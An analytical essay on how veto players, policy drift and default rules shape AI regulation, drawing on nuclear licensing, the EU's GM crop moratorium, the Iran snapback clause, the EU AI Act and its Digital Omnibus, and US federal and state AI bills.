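The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term "policy drift" to explain how a policy can change greatly while its text stays the same. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004), he questioned the view that American social policy had been stable since the 1970s. Most programmes had survived attempts to cut them, but the risks people faced had changed and the programmes had not kept up. Hacker and Pierson use the federal minimum wage as an example in *Stalemate State*. Congress sets it in dollars and inflation reduces its value, so an employer who wants it lower only has to prevent an increase.

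*Litigating Policy Drift* traces drift to two kinds of rigidity, frozen thresholds and frozen categories, and AI rules can have both. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer can reach that ability with an eighth as much and escape the law. But if developers also spend more computation on each model, the law covers more of them. Drift can therefore make an AI law stricter or laxer. A law with no threshold can drift too, because permission to train any model allows more as models become more capable.

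Drift can weaken a rule while the veto players at 3, 5 and 8 on the scale of strictness are deadlocked. Suppose a rule starts at 7, and advances in AI make the same text work like a rule at 6, then 5, then 4. The player at 8 wants to restore it, but the player at 3 refuses every time, so the rule loses three points of strictness without a vote. Once it works like a rule at 2, the player at 3 wants a stricter rule too, even though no player's preferences have changed, and will accept anything stricter up to 4. If it falls to 0, that player will accept anything up to 6.

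In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) describe the same process, in which drift moves a policy out of the range where vetoes protect it. They add that big reforms usually need new legislators or a change of opinion as well. Of the four American policies they studied, drift in health care and welfare ended in major legislation, while drift in labour law and disability insurance did not. They chose the cases to vary in outcome, so the even split doesn't show how often drift leads to major legislation.

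Drift also benefits some actors, who may be powerful by the time anyone notices it. Most of the drift Galvin and Hacker describe is slow and hard to see. AI progress is fast and public, which should bring a reaction sooner, but once the most permissive veto player wants a stricter rule, there is also less time to adopt one while it would still be useful.

Sometimes change makes a policy worse for everybody, which Callander and Martin (2025) call decay in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*. One of their examples is twentieth-century copyright law, which fits the training of large language models badly. Decay can break a deadlock because everyone gains from a repair, but an opposition party may block the repair if voters will blame the government for the damage. In 2024, Senate Republicans blocked a border security bill that one of their own members had negotiated and that gave them much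 of what they had long wanted. Donald Trump had argued that passing it would help Joe Biden win re-election. An AI law that both parties thought was broken could stay broken for the same reason.

Legislators can also respond to drift in advance by letting an agency adjust the rule. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) avoid the term "status quo" in their model because a statute can stay fixed while the policy made under it, or the outcome, changes. They find that legislators who can't agree on a new rule may still agree to delegate, because they all dislike unpredictable swings. In their example, the two legislators whose consent is needed want outcomes of 0 and 2. The outcome is now 1.5, and events will move it to 1 or 2 with equal probability. Both would rather delegate to an agency, as long as its preferred outcome is between about 1.39 and 1.54.

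The direction of technological change is easier to guess in AI. If both legislators knew that the outcome would move to 2, the acceptable range would become about 1.65 to 1.77. They could still agree to delegate, but only to an agency closer to the legislator whom drift would favour.

### The same vetoes with the opposite default

Some technologies have an approval regime, in which nobody may go ahead until an authority says yes. When several authorities can act only unanimously, the outcome can depend on whether development is allowed or forbidden by default. For example, three of five authorities might approve of a company developing a new kind of AI while two object. Development would go ahead if it were allowed unless all five objected, but not if it were forbidden unless all five approved.

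Suppose each of the five authorities is equally likely to approve or object, independently of the others. Under the permissive default, development stops only if all five object, which happens in one case out of 32, so it goes ahead 97 percent of the time. Under the approval default, all five must approve, so it goes ahead 3 percent of the time. The default decides the outcome in the 30 cases where the authorities disagree. With a sixth authority, it decides 62 cases out of 64. Unless the authorities all think alike, adding more of them makes the existing default more likely to decide the outcome.

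The default matters even when most authorities are worried. If each of five authorities is 90 percent likely to object, development has a 41 percent chance of going ahead under the permissive default, the same as when five developers each decided alone. Under the approval default, the chance is one in 100,000.

### US reactor licensing

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. The NRC has up to five commissioners, who decide by majority vote. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, in a discussion of AI pauses, repeats a popular claim that the NRC prevented anyone from building a nuclear plant in the United States from 1975 to 2023.

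Taken literally, this is false. Utilities finished dozens of reactors they had ordered earlier, and the number in operation roughly doubled between 1975 and 1990. It is true that no reactor ordered after 1975 started up until 2023, but licensing was only one of the reasons.

The slump began before the NRC existed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974 because they expected to sell less electricity and had trouble raising money. The NRC (1982) counted another 55 cancellations between fiscal year 1975 and the end of 1981. Of these plants, 40 were still waiting for a construction permit and 15 already had one.

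*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (General Accounting Office, 1980) gives five main reasons why power plants of all kinds were cancelled or delayed. Growth in demand had fallen sharply, financing was difficult, regulation was slow and uncoordinated, the future of nuclear power was uncertain, and builders were short of materials and skilled workers. These causes are hard to separate, since a utility that waits longer for a permit may also pay more interest. Licensing probably made the slump worse, but it can't have caused all of it.

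A second wave of applications is a better test, because the NRC approved many of them. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to build 31 reactors, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear renaissance in the United States*. On 9 February 2012 the commissioners voted 4–1 to license two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to ENR's *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia*. The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists 14 reactors licensed by April 2018, including those whose owners later gave up their licences. All but the two at Vogtle never produced power, because natural gas was cheap, demand for electricity grew slowly, and investors were reluctant.

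An approval regime can therefore stop a technology, but licensing alone had less effect on American reactors than their record suggests. AI developers have eager customers and investors, so a licensing system for frontier models would probably be the main constraint on them, and they would have more reason to fight it than the utilities did.

### The European halt in approvals of genetically modified crops

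The European case is closer to pure deadlock. Under a 1990 directive, nobody could put a genetically modified (GM) crop on the market in the European Union without authorisation. A company applied in one country, and if another country objected, the European Commission drafted a decision for a committee of national representatives. The committee needed a qualified majority of 62 out of 87 weighted votes to approve it, so 26 votes could block it. The proposal then went to national ministers, who needed the same majority. If they hadn't acted within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the proposal itself.

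The EU stopped approving new GM products after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Their combined 30 votes could block a qualified majority. Under the written rules, that wasn't enough to stop an approval, because a deadlock among ministers would pass the decision to the Commission. The halt lasted partly because the Commission held back from taking applications that far. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium in practice and had unduly delayed its approval procedures.

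The halt ended on 19 May 2004, after the EU passed new labelling and tracing rules. Ministers had again failed to agree, over an insect-resistant sweet maize called Bt11, but this time the Commission used its power to approve imports of it as food. Deadlock among governments, which had helped to keep GM products out in 1999, now led to an approval. An AI licensing system would also depend crucially on what happens at the last stage if the authorities disagree or don't answer.

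The European default also applied only in Europe. Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, and the global area planted with them roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004.

### Who sets the default

Both approval regimes are older than the industries they govern. The US government kept nuclear technology to itself from 1946, and Congress required licences when it first let private companies build reactors in 1954. The European directive came four years before American shops sold the first GM food crop, a tomato. Legislators therefore didn't have to take away a freedom that an established industry was already using.

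AI developed under the general rule that people may write and run software without asking permission. No legislature had to vote for that rule, but leaving it in place is still a choice. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom as saying that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action".

Replacing the permissive default with a licensing requirement would take a new law. In Congress, its supporters would have to win the House, the Senate and usually the president, and until they did, deadlock would leave developers free to continue. Deadlock would favour restraint only after the law passed, so developers have more reason to resist a change of default than to resist a decision about any single model. Smaller laws also change the default. A state AI law stays in force unless somebody repeals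 or overrides it, and the EU had to pass an amendment to delay parts of its AI Act.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date lets legislators decide in advance what happens if they later deadlock. If a two-year AI pause, or a two-year permission to develop AI, needs unanimous renewal, a single objector can end it. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something similar for public spending in 1896. As Rae interprets Wicksell's scheme, the government would need unanimous consent to continue spending as well as to increase it.

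The UN Security Council used two such devices in Resolution 2231, which put the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran into effect. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Galbraith (2015) explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that Western negotiators worried they might not have the votes to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke its promises. The resolution therefore allowed any country in the deal to report "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. The resolution also had an ordinary expiry date, 18 October 2025, after which countries could no longer use this option.

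France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief, which required nine votes in favour and no veto. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension, according to UN News' *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025). China and Russia could have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones, which would happen if the Council did nothing.

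According to Galbraith, the drafters of such a clause must choose who can activate it, what they must believe or show first, and how soon it takes effect. An AI agreement could let any member end everyone's permission to train larger models by reporting a dangerous capability, or let any member end a pause by reporting that another had cheated. Galbraith argues that an easier exit makes hesitant countries more willing to agree. A government that would veto a permanent limit on AI might accept one that lapses in two years, though the limit's supporters would then have to win agreement again to keep it.

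Even an automatic reversion needs people to carry it out. According to Security Council Report, China and Russia maintain that the sanctions on Iran never validly returned and that the resolution expired in October. If a permission to develop AI lapsed on a set date, governments that disputed the lapse could likewise let their own developers continue.

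## Joint decisions in the European Union and the AI Act

The national governments that deadlocked over genetically modified crops also write the European Union's AI rules, together with the European Parliament. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave the best-known explanation of why governments that decide jointly can keep policies that few of them would choose again. His reasoning implies that the EU would find it hard both to adopt AI rules and to change them. The AI Act did take about 39 months to pass, but the EU then took only about eight months to postpone much of it.

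### The joint-decision trap

Scharpf (1988) wrote *The Joint-Decision Trap* to explain why the European Community, the EU's predecessor, neither progressed nor fell apart. He compared it with West Germany. The German upper house, the Bundesrat, represents the governments of the Länder (the German states), whereas US senators answer to voters. After a constitutional reform in 1969, the federal government and the eleven Länder also jointly planned and paid for university buildings, regional industry and farm modernisation.

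The trap arises when the central government can act only if the member governments agree, and their agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. Policy then tends to be worse than a single government of similar size and resources could achieve. Yet the arrangement survives because those with the power to change it see no small step that would leave them better off.

For example, when recession hit after 1974, unemployment rose sharply in old industrial areas that had been too prosperous to qualify for regional aid. The Länder that already received aid wouldn't give any of it up, so the federal government found extra money for the newly depressed areas and kept paying the original recipients.

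If talks to change a joint policy fail, the existing policy stays in force as the "reversion point", so one government that is satisfied with it can keep it in place for everybody. If members have also given up their right to act separately, a deadlock can leave nobody able to deal with a new problem.

The trap can preserve too much government action as easily as too little. In the 1960s France wanted to sell its food in Germany, and Germany wanted to protect its farmers' high prices. The Common Agricultural Policy satisfied both countries by opening the market and guaranteeing prices close to German levels, far above world market prices. Farmers produced more than anyone would buy, and by 1984 the policy accounted for about 65 percent of the Community's spending.

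Scharpf blames both the unanimity rule and the way governments negotiate. When they engage in what he calls bargaining, each looks after itself and rejects anything worse than what it already has. When they engage in problem-solving, they pursue a shared goal and choose a policy separately from deciding who pays. Suppose moving 20 million marks from region A to region B would cost A 20 million and bring B benefits worth 30 million. Problem-solvers would move the money, but bargainers would do so only if somebody compensated A.

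Critics of veto player theory point out that compensation is often possible, but Scharpf thinks it fails when a loss can't be measured, as with national sovereignty, or when a policy would bring certain losses and uncertain benefits. An AI pause would have both problems. A government can roughly estimate what its companies would lose by slowing down, but it can't put a price on a catastrophe that may never happen.

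Problem-solving requires trust and breaks down easily, because honest disagreement about the goal can look like betrayal. A shared sense of vulnerability helps. Scharpf's example is the small European states, which reach consensus more readily than large ones. Governments that shared a fear of AI might also find it easier to agree.

The German vetoes also persisted despite the frustration they caused. The Länder seldom refused outright, but accepted federal policies in return for more money and more control. The federal share of total tax revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983. Because it faced urgent problems, the federal government always preferred an immediate compromise to a fight over who should have a veto. Governments that negotiate an AI treaty in a hurry might likewise give each other vetoes that they later regret.

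### Routes around national vetoes

Scharpf later narrowed the theory. He had written the article before the Community launched its programme to complete a single market by 1992, and he admits with some embarrassment that he had not foreseen it. In *Community and Autonomy* (2010), Scharpf distinguishes decisions that need the governments' agreement from those that EU bodies can take without it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces competition law against companies and governments. The European Court of Justice interprets the treaties, and member states can overturn its interpretation only if they all agree on a treaty amendment and ratify it.

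These powers are better suited to removing national rules than to creating common ones. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the Court held that Germany couldn't keep out a French liqueur for containing less alcohol than German law required. One lawsuit was enough to remove the barrier, whereas a common European standard would have needed legislation, which several actors could have vetoed.

The Court's rulings also made legislation easier by making deadlock less attractive. According to Scharpf's *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (2016), governments came to prefer common standards to the uncertainty of accepting each other's products on the Court's terms. This helped persuade them to agree to more majority voting in the 1980s.

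Governments also agree more easily on common rules for products than on common rules for how companies make them. A country can keep out an imported toy that breaks its safety rules, so differing toy standards obstruct trade, which gives every government a reason to want a single standard. But a country generally can't keep out a toy because the foreign factory pays low wages, so countries with lax production rules have a cost advantage that they would lose under a common rule.

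The AI Act mostly resembles a product rule, because it covers anyone who puts an AI system or model on the EU market, including American companies. A limit on how fast developers may train models would be closer to a production rule. The EU could hardly enforce it in California or Beijing, and European governments with AI developers of their own would worry about handicapping them. The EU could refuse entry to models whose makers had exceeded the limit, but this would not affect a company that kept a model for internal use.

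A worried country might also struggle to go further alone. According to the AI Act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. A preamble isn't binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the law. This is the loss of independent action that Scharpf described, and here it makes restraint harder.

### How the EU makes laws today

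For most EU laws, only the Commission can make a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, must then approve the same text. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, however large they are, and an abstention counts as a vote against.

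Unanimity would be much harder to reach. If each of 27 governments independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree about 6 percent of the time, while at least 15 would agree almost every time.

Formally, then, no single government can keep the others bound to an old AI law or stop them from passing a new one, but Scharpf reports that the Council generally seeks consensus even when a majority would be enough. West German ministers did the same in the 1970s. Länder that would have gained from outvoting a neighbour refused to do so, because they shared an interest in preventing the federal government from playing them off against each other.

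Under majority voting, the Commission and Parliament also have vetoes. The Commission can keep a law in force by declining to propose its repeal, even if most governments and most members of Parliament now oppose the law. Scharpf therefore still treats EU legislation as a joint-decision system. But in his 2016 paper he accepts that the system produces more legislation than the number of vetoes would predict, because the Commission and its allies use package deals, choose a favourable legal basis or move a dispute to a different set of negotiators.

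The joint-decision trap seems to apply to today's EU in a weaker form. One determined government can delay a law and extract concessions, but it needs allies to block the law. Treaty changes still require unanimity, so the trap still applies in full to anything that would alter the EU's own powers.

### The making of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by the risk of their use, from banned uses such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, to uses that needed little or no regulation. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) recounts that Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations.

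The AI Act talks nearly failed over the rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy campaigned to let the makers of these models regulate themselves. Silicon UK's *EU Countries Endorse AI Act, Due Next Month* (2024) reports that the three countries feared red tape would hold European companies back, while Parliament thought the technology too important to leave to companies. Negotiators reached a deal that December after more than 36 hours of talks.

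Under the compromise, makers of general-purpose models have limited duties, mainly about transparency, and those whose models pose "systemic risks" have stricter ones, as ERTICO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) act* explains. The second group must test these models, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that figure without a new law, which gives the Act some protection against drift.

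A pure joint-decision trap would have produced a different result. Under unanimity, France alone could have kept the EU without rules for foundation models by refusing the whole chapter. Under majority voting, France, Germany and Italy together had about 47 percent of the EU's population, far more than the 35 percent needed to block, but they were one country short of the required four. A fourth might well have joined them. But because Parliament was insisting on the chapter, blocking it would have meant stopping a law they otherwise supported.

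The result was weaker than Parliament wanted but stricter than self-regulation. The veto player model can explain this if the three governments preferred the whole package to no AI Act. The main evidence that they did is that they approved the package, so this explanation again risks inferring preferences from the outcome it is meant to explain.

Even after the December deal, a small national party could delay approval. Germany didn't say it was ready to approve the Act until January 2024, when the Free Democratic Party, a junior partner in its coalition, dropped its objections. The party had a veto over Germany's vote, though not over the law itself. Parliament approved the Act in March. All 27 governments voted for it on 21 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024), and it entered into force on 1 August.

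The unanimous vote fits Scharpf's picture of a Council that seeks consensus, but governments also sometimes vote for a law they know will pass anyway. The Act is only a mild restraint, because it requires developers of the largest models to manage risks but not to slow down.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations for these in May 2023, but the organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

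The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late standards and to slow preparations in the member states. It postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems built into products such as lifts and medical devices start eight months later, on 2 August 2028.

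Some smaller changes also loosen the Act. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. But the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to frontier AI, did not change, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out.

The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on marketing AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which remove clothes from people in photographs, and other systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. It also forbids people to use AI for this purpose. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification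 of EU rules* that the ban followed a scandal over images made with xAI's Grok.

| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Deal between Parliament and Council | December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's approval | March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
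| Total time | about 39 months | about 8 months |

### Whether loosening was easier than tightening

The EU loosened its AI rules about five times as fast as it had tightened them, but the two laws differ in several other ways that would also affect their speed. If the EU generally loosens AI rules that much faster, restraint would be harder to maintain, because a strict rule could be removed much faster than it was adopted.

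One difference is that the Omnibus had a deadline. It entered into force six days before the high-risk duties it postponed would have started. The Council gave the postponement "utmost priority" for this reason, according to the official statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deadline probably explains much of why the stages after the negotiators reached a deal took less than three months for the Omnibus and almost eight for the AI Act, although the AI Act was also longer and had to wait for Germany. But most of the gap comes from the negotiations before the deal, which lasted about 32 months for the AI Act and less than six for the Omnibus.

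The default in the Omnibus talks favoured supporters of strict rules. The high-risk duties would have applied on time if the talks had failed, so anyone who wanted them only had to refuse a deal. The Greens and the Left said that there was no need to reopen the Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The likelier explanation for this is that this particular default had become unattractive, not that strict rules are easy to undo even when the default protects them. Even a supporter of strict rules might prefer duties that start late to duties that companies don't know how to meet. If loosening were easy in general, the Omnibus should have gone well beyond changing the dates, and it mostly didn't. Datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) describes the relief apart from the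 postponement as somewhat more limited than expected. Several groups on the right and in the centre complained that the Omnibus did too little to simplify the Act, and the conservative ECR group announced that it would abstain for that reason. Raposo (2026), a lawyer who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

The Omnibus was also a much smaller job. The AI Act has 113 articles, and legislators had to define AI, decide which uses were dangerous, set up new authorities, and then deal with a kind of model that the first draft had barely considered. The Omnibus mainly moved dates, which are easy to bargain over because people who disagree about whether a rule is wise can still agree that it should apply from December 2027.

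The nudification ban is the best evidence that a change to the Act can pass quickly even when it tightens the rules. The ban took less time to become law than the postponement did, because the Grok scandal broke after the Commission had proposed the postponement. However, the ban was narrow, the harm was easy to see and hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps. A limit on frontier training would have none of these advantages.

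Combining the ban with the postponement looks like a typical European package deal, since the Greens and the Left disliked the delay and welcomed the ban. This may have smoothed the negotiations, but Parliament probably didn't need it to find a majority. The two groups have about 100 members. Even if all of them had voted for the package and would have opposed a postponement alone, the postponement would still have passed by about 320 votes to 160.

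Strict rules still differ from permissive ones in that they need preparation, although this has little to do with vetoes. The high-risk duties needed standards, national authorities and people to check compliance before they could work properly, and delays in any of these became an argument for postponement. A licensing system for frontier models would have the same weakness if its tests or inspectors weren't ready by the starting date.

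Legislators can reduce this risk by providing a substitute for missing standards. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a code of practice instead. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't change them. For high-risk systems, the standards organisations had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026. If the others are still missing in late 2027, the governments and Parliament will face the same choice again.

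## US veto points, from SB 1047 to federal preemption

Americans who want looser AI rules have had less success than their European counterparts. Since 2025 they have tried to get Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws, but they hadn't succeeded by early December 2026. Supporters of a federal law to restrain frontier AI hadn't succeeded either.

### Where a federal bill can die

A federal bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, whose chair can kill it by never putting it on the agenda. If the committee approves it, the majority's leaders still decide whether the full chamber votes on it. In mid-September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill,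 according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

A senator can try to pass a bill without the usual floor procedure by asking for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. On 16 September, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried this with the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have a shutdown mechanism controlled by the developer, not the government. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. Thirteen days later, Ted Cruz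 of Texas blocked an AI risk management bill by the Democrat Mark Warner in the same way, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

These objections were weaker than a veto because they blocked only a shortcut, and the Senate's leaders could still have brought up either bill in the ordinary way. But that takes floor time, which leaders save for their priorities. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill, or Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence. Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders's bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

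Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, because a minority can otherwise prolong it and prevent a vote (a filibuster). Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. A court may later strike the law down. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its two-year term ends, next on 3 January 2027, must start again.

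### Krehbiel's pivotal-voter model

Political scientist Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* argues that the vote that matters most is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that gives a bill a simple majority. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the order of moves. The median legislator proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. If there is a bill, the legislator whose vote would end a filibuster decides whether to let it through, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may override a veto.

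Suppose we rank the 100 senators from the one who wants the laxest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest. Tightening a rule takes 60 votes, so its supporters need everyone from the 100th senator down to the 41st. If the president vetoes the bill, they need 67 votes, which means everyone down to the 34th. Loosening a rule also takes 60 votes, so its supporters need everyone from the 1st senator up to the 60th.

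Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the president prefers a policy at 1, the 34th senator prefers 3, the 41st 4, the median senator 5 and the 60th 6.

| Current rule | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 5 | The 34th senator will accept anything below 5, so Congress can override the veto |
| 2 | almost 4 | The 34th senator will accept anything below 4 |
| 3 to 6 | no change | Either the 34th or the 60th senator refuses |
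| 7 | just above 5 | The 60th senator agrees to loosen the rule, and the president signs |

The range from 3 to 6 is the gridlock interval, where no change can pass. At 3.5, at least 60 senators want a stricter rule but can't pass one because they need 67 votes. The table shows that a very weak rule can be changed more than a moderately weak one, which is why policy drift can end a deadlock.

The president's veto can also protect strict rules. Suppose the next president's favourite policy is 8 and the 67th senator's is 7. Supporters of tighter rules now need only 60 votes, while their opponents need 67 to loosen existing rules. The gridlock interval moves to between 4 and 7, although no senator has changed position.

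The model predicts that successful bills will usually have large, bipartisan majorities. It also predicts deadlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, as Krehbiel (1996) argued in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, because one party seldom has 60 senators who agree. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) reports that earlier studies gave only weak support to the central prediction, that Congress passes fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wider. The paper found stronger support after separating laws that divide people by ideology from those that don't.

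AI may be a hard case for the model, which has no parties, no interest groups and only one dimension of disagreement, as Magazinnik points out. In the model, the median legislator can also propose anything, so it can't explain why leaders never brought the eleven House bills to a vote. And if Kennedy and Paul, two conservative Republicans, disagree about a kill switch, a senator's general ideology is a poor guide to where that senator falls in the model's ordering.

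### California, New York and Illinois

In the US, only states have passed laws that specifically bind frontier developers. California nearly enacted a much stronger one in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

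The California Senate passed SB 1047 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. An override would have required 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, so if members had voted the same way, it would have failed in the Assembly by six votes. California's legislators hadn't overridden any governor in more than four decades.

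Newsom objected that size and cost are poor measures of danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as harmful, and that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. These are objections to the design of SB 1047 more than to regulating AI, and Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on a replacement. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

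| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, and large developers must publish it |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

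SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release.

In New York, the governor's power to veto was enough to weaken a bill. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report serious incidents, and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

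Illinois then adopted an audit requirement like the one California had given up. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

Each state has its own veto points, but a proposal that fails in one state can pass in another. If a federal bill has to clear five hurdles with an even chance at each, it has about a 3 percent chance of passing. If each of 50 states independently has a 5 percent chance of passing a law, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. Real states aren't independent, since they copy each other and hear from the same lobbyists. But one state's law may be enough, because a developer that wants customers in California has to obey California's law wherever it trains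 its models.

Here the unilateralist's curse favours restraint. When any one state can regulate alone, the most worried state decides, and its worry may be mistaken. People who complain about a "patchwork" of state laws are more or less making this objection. Dispersed authority in the United States therefore adds vetoes within each government, but it also gives AI legislation more chances to pass because any of the fifty states can act.

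### Attempts to override the states

Congress can remove all these state rules with a single law. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Republicans chose this bill because budget rules exempt it from the filibuster, which meant the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. The same rules require every provision to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

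The moratorium still failed. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because supporters, including Cruz, voted to strike it once they knew they had lost. Supporters needed only half the Senate and couldn't get it, so the moratorium was blocked by the need to pass a second chamber rather than by a minority overruling a majority.

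Late in 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. This time they needed 60 votes in the Senate because Democrats could filibuster, and some Republicans also opposed it. The leaders left it out of the bill in December.

On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration found onerous. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a frontier safety law.

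Courts could still help either side. The order's supporters argue that one state's AI law can unlawfully burden commerce in the rest of the country. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside the state. The First Amendment may be a bigger threat to the state laws, because they compel companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate certain content.

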